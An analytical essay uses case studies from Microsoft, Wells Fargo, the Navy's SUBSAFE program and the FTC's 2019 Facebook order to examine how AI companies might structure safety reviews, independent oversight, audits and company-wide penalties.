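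In May 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government had set up to investigate major cyberattacks, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable.

The hackers had a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 to confirm the identity of people using its consumer email. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large outage. It did not finish building an automatic system, so the old key still worked two years later. Another flaw let the key open government and business accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion using logs that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra.

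The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and concluded that the company had drifted from Gates's memo. Other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. It soon realized that it had no evidence for this explanation but did not correct it until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

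The board did not blame the 2014 reorganization, and other causes could have intervened in the nine years between it and the failure. The failure also shows a limit of launch reviews. Microsoft's worst decision was to stop replacing the keys, which did not involve launching a product. Even when a team updated an old product, the SDL's current requirements applied only to the new features. Similarly, an AI company with an excellent launch review could let the monitoring of a two-year-old model lapse without any reviewer hearing about it.

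### What a security bonus was worth

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent staff a memo titled *Prioritizing security above all else*. The company's head of security, Charlie Bell, announced that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security milestones, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is tying executive pay to security performance*.

In its 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before its annual meeting, Microsoft explained how this worked. Financial results determined 70% of Nadella's cash bonus and an assessment by the board determined 30%. Security made up a third of the assessed part, or 10% of the whole. The directors scored him at 140% on security and at 151.67% on the assessed part overall, so his bonus as a share of its target was

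0.7 × 117% + 0.3 × 151.67% = 127.4%

Security contributed 14 of those percentage points. If the directors had given him zero for security, his bonus would have been about 11% smaller. His base salary was $2.5 million and his target bonus was three times that, so the difference would have been about $1 million, in a year when his total pay was $96.5 million.

Most of the rest was a share award whose size depended on revenue growth in four parts of the business and on shareholder returns. The next year his pay fell to $90.6 million on weaker Xbox revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). If Xbox explains the whole drop, the weaker revenue cost him about six times as much as a complete failure on security would have.

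Managers can still infer from a bonus this small what their boss will ask about. But Microsoft's chief executive earns far more for growth than for security, so the imbalance in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model remains.

### Wells Fargo's independent retail bank

For years, branch employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. They did it to meet sales goals set by the retail division, the Community Bank. The bank's independent directors investigated with the help of a law firm and published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), based on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

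Wells Fargo told its divisions to "run it like you own it", and they had their own risk and personnel staff. The Community Bank's risk officer reported to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and had only a secondary reporting line to central management. The company's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could raise a problem with the chief executive or the board but could not order a division to change anything.

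In September 2012 Loughlin asked the Community Bank to explain its sales goals to a committee of senior managers and found the presentation dismissive. A week later, at a meeting of West Coast managers, two of them told him about the pressure to sell. Tolstedt then called the executive in charge of the region and told her to stop talking to Loughlin. That October, the division's head of strategy wrote to Loughlin that setting goals was a balancing act, and quoted the investor Charlie Munger's remark that high goals "increase the percentage of cheating".

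The division had a usable measure of the problem in the share of new accounts that customers put money into. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% by 2012, which suggests that many people had accounts they did not want. It rose above 95% by 2016, after the division had eased its goals.

The directors heard little of this. The board's risk committee had asked for the total number of people fired across the division, but in May 2015 managers reported only 230. The directors learned from the bank's settlements with regulators in September 2016 that the total was about 5,300 over roughly five years. Internal auditors had examined the relevant controls and found most effective. They did not think it was their job to ask why so many employees were cheating.

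The bank then abolished sales goals in its branches. It moved 4,100 risk employees from the divisions to the central risk organization in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 the next year. Senior leaders also lost pay in amounts that a division manager would find hard to treat as a routine business expense. The total was more than $180 million, including about $69 million for the chief executive, John Stumpf, and $66 million for Tolstedt.

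The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) called such investigations only nominally independent. The directors released their report two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep them, and they blamed the division's leaders and the decentralized structure more than themselves. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice. The report's emails and account data are more reliable than its division of blame.

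### A penalty that every division felt

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million over the fake accounts, about three days of its profit that year. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the whole bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had improved its governance and risk controls and an outside reviewer had examined the changes. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025.

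The growth cap cost Wells Fargo more the longer it took to fix its controls, whereas a fine is paid only once. The cap also applied to divisions that had nothing to do with the fake accounts, so an executive who wanted to lend more to large companies had a reason to care how the branches behaved. When the cap ended, the bank gave each full-time employee $2,000.

Regulators eventually accepted that Wells Fargo's controls had improved, which is the best available evidence that the reforms worked. No one can say how much of the improvement came from the asset cap, because the bank also centralized its risk staff, abolished the sales goals and hired a chief executive from outside in 2019. Progress was also slow. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over its handling of car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, although some of that conduct dated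 from before the cap.

The cap also affected people who had done nothing wrong. In 2020 the Federal Reserve had to relax it so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

### The Navy's separate technical authority

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Within months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program deliberately limited to the parts of a submarine that keep water out and those that let the crew recover from flooding.

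SUBSAFE divides authority over a submarine among three groups. A program manager is responsible for the budget and schedule. Independent engineers, known as the technical authority, decide which designs and repairs are acceptable. A separate safety and quality office checks that the work meets the requirements. The program manager can choose the cheapest or fastest option, but only from those the engineers have approved, and cannot waive a requirement to meet a deadline.

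The Navy certifies a submarine only if the builders produce what it calls "objective quality evidence", such as inspection records for a weld or test results for a piece of steel. An experienced engineer's confidence that a weld is sound does not count as evidence. Auditors examine each submarine before certification and also inspect the shipyards.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more by now. It has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines and training have improved in other ways since 1963, so SUBSAFE cannot account for all of this very large drop.

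Even this program needed changes after a review in the mid-1980s, when the Navy set up an independent safety and quality office to tighten compliance. The program also depends on honest evidence. Between 1985 and 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for more than 240 batches of steel meant for submarines. The paperwork was complete, and nobody noticed the false results for decades.

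SUBSAFE has advantages that an AI company lacks. The Navy is the only customer, can wait for a submarine, and understands flooding well enough to write precise standards. Still, investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended a similar separation of powers for NASA, which works on less familiar problems. An AI company could let a product manager decide on features and dates but give someone without a launch target the sole right to waive a safety test. BP's central safety function after the Deepwater Horizon spill was close to this arrangement.

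### The 2019 order against Facebook

At Microsoft, top management could overrule the security adviser. In July 2019 the FTC tried to restrict even Facebook's chief executive, after accusing the company of breaking an earlier promise about users' privacy. Facebook, now called Meta, paid $5 billion and accepted a 20-year order that also covers Instagram and WhatsApp.

Under the order, staff must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and document their decisions. Compliance officers run the program, and only an independent committee of the board can remove them. An outside assessor approved by the FTC gathers its own evidence and reports to that committee every quarter. Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must personally certify that the company is following the order, and a false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties.

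The assessor had to gather evidence because the outside assessments required by an earlier order, from 2012, had fallen short. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working, although Facebook had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained Facebook users' data.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the 2019 settlement. They argued that it did not change Facebook's business model or hold Zuckerberg personally responsible. Investors seemed relieved, since Facebook's share price rose when news of the expected fine came out.

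In May 2023 the FTC charged Meta with failing to comply fully. It alleged the company had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in the Messenger Kids app and misrepresented how much private data some app developers could get. The outside assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. Meta called the action a political stunt and challenged it in court.

The charge suggests that the order did not secure full compliance, but also that the new assessor did a better job than the old one. The FTC learned about weaknesses that Meta might not have volunteered. One FTC proposal would have barred Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program fully complied. This would have worked somewhat like the Wells Fargo cap, because one division's failure could have delayed launches across the company.

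### What the cases have in common

Under both Microsoft's early program and SUBSAFE, specialists outside the team seeking a release could block it. Wells Fargo's central risk staff lacked this power, and Tolstedt could ignore them for years. A separate reporting line and real authority to block releases seem to get a division to comply in the first place.

Outside verification and a penalty that affects the whole company seem to matter more for keeping a rule in force. Microsoft's security program had no strong version of either, and managers could let standards decline without having to explain why. The Federal Reserve could wait seven years for results at Wells Fargo. SUBSAFE's auditors are part of the Navy, so outsiders may not be essential if people in the organization remember very clearly why the rule exists. Four cases are too few to settle this, especially since people remember these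 four because something went wrong.

The table compares these features with what is publicly known about AI safety at five companies.

| | Strongest example | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a launch | Navy's technical authority | An executive committee, for severe unresolved risks | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Unnamed senior leaders | The Chief AI Officer, who runs the lab, or a director under him | Nobody named |
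| Safety staff report outside the division | Navy | Partly: one team is in global affairs | Yes, for the Office of Responsible AI | Not stated | Partly: there is a separate governance team | Not stated |
| Safety affects top pay | Wells Fargo, after the scandal | None disclosed | Cybersecurity only | None disclosed | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Outside audit of compliance with its AI framework | Facebook's privacy assessor | No | No | No | No | No |
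| Penalty felt by the whole company | Wells Fargo's growth cap | EU fines | EU fines | EU fines | EU fines | EU fines, perhaps based only on the AI unit's revenue |

Microsoft comes closest to having these features, largely because it has had central reviewers for longer. Meta has an outside assessor who can examine how Instagram handles photographs, but it has not promised an outside audit of its policy on biological weapons. Illinois now requires audits, so the row on audits may soon change.

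### Three lines of defense

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt a standard arrangement from banking. The people who build and run products form the first line and are responsible for the risks they create. Specialists in risk and compliance form the second, and they advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. Internal auditors form the third. They check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and they report to the board rather than to management.

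Suppose a product team wants to connect its assistant to users' bank accounts. The team's manager would have to identify what could go wrong and add safeguards. A central risk specialist would question the manager's assessment and might ask for more tests. Months later, an auditor would check whether the tests took place, whether anyone acted on the results, and whether other teams had made similar changes without telling the specialist. The auditor would report to the board, even if the chief executive disliked the findings.

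Schuett argued that the model could reveal risks that nobody was responsible for, improve a company's risk management and help the board oversee executives. In another paper that year, he argued for internal audit in particular, saying that auditors could find practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

Wells Fargo complicates the case for this proposal because it already used the language of lines of defense while employees were opening fake accounts. The risk officer in its first line reported to the head of the division. Its second line could not require changes, and its auditors did not look for the cause of the misconduct. A company would gain very little by only renaming its existing teams. The bank's experience supports giving the second line authority to stop work and telling auditors to investigate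 patterns as well as individual controls.

### Cost, delay, box-ticking and capture

Some of the objections are easier to answer than others. Cost should not be a serious obstacle for companies this large, because auditors can learn a great deal from a sample. If product teams skip the required review for a share p of launches, the chance that a random sample of n launches includes at least one skipped review is

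1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If teams skip 2% of reviews, an audit of a sample of 100 launches will catch at least one skipped review about 87% of the time. At two days per launch, the audit would take 200 days, or roughly a year's work for one auditor. The auditor must choose the sample from a list of everything the company launched, because the review office's own records would not include a launch that bypassed review, as Microsoft's test in India did.

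Delay is a stronger objection. In the published version of Microsoft's process, a final review could take from a few days to six weeks, and an AI company may replace its best model within a few months. Microsoft reduced delays by assigning an adviser at the planning stage, so that most problems came up long before launch. An AI company could do the same, but it would have to let reviewers see unfinished products. It could also apply the stricter checks only to products with new abilities or many more users, but it would then have to stop teams from describing large changes as small ones.

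A review can also become a form that people fill in without thinking. PwC's assessment of Facebook had this problem, and some of the controls that Wells Fargo's auditors approved probably did too. Companies are more tempted to make each review routine as they review more launches. NPR reported in 2025 that Meta planned to let software handle up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Meta replied that it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complex issues. That may be a good use of the experts' time, but only if the software can recognize which issues are new. Auditors could test this by fully reviewing a random sample of products rated low-risk and counting how many deserved a higher rating.

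The hardest problem is that a division may gradually win over its reviewers. They need the division's cooperation to get information, and they may hope to work there one day. In 2013 Wells Fargo moved the secondary reporting line of the Community Bank's risk officer to Loughlin, the chief risk officer, but left her primary reporting line unchanged. Loughlin found her more open afterward, but still not open enough. Someone outside the division therefore has to decide reviewers' pay and promotions.

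Outside auditors face similar pressure if the company chooses and pays them, which is why the FTC kept the right to approve Facebook's assessor. But a government can withdraw its oversight, as the Department of Homeland Security did in January 2025 when it dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Ten months earlier they had called for an overhaul of Microsoft's security culture, and after the dismissals the board could not check whether Microsoft had made the changes.
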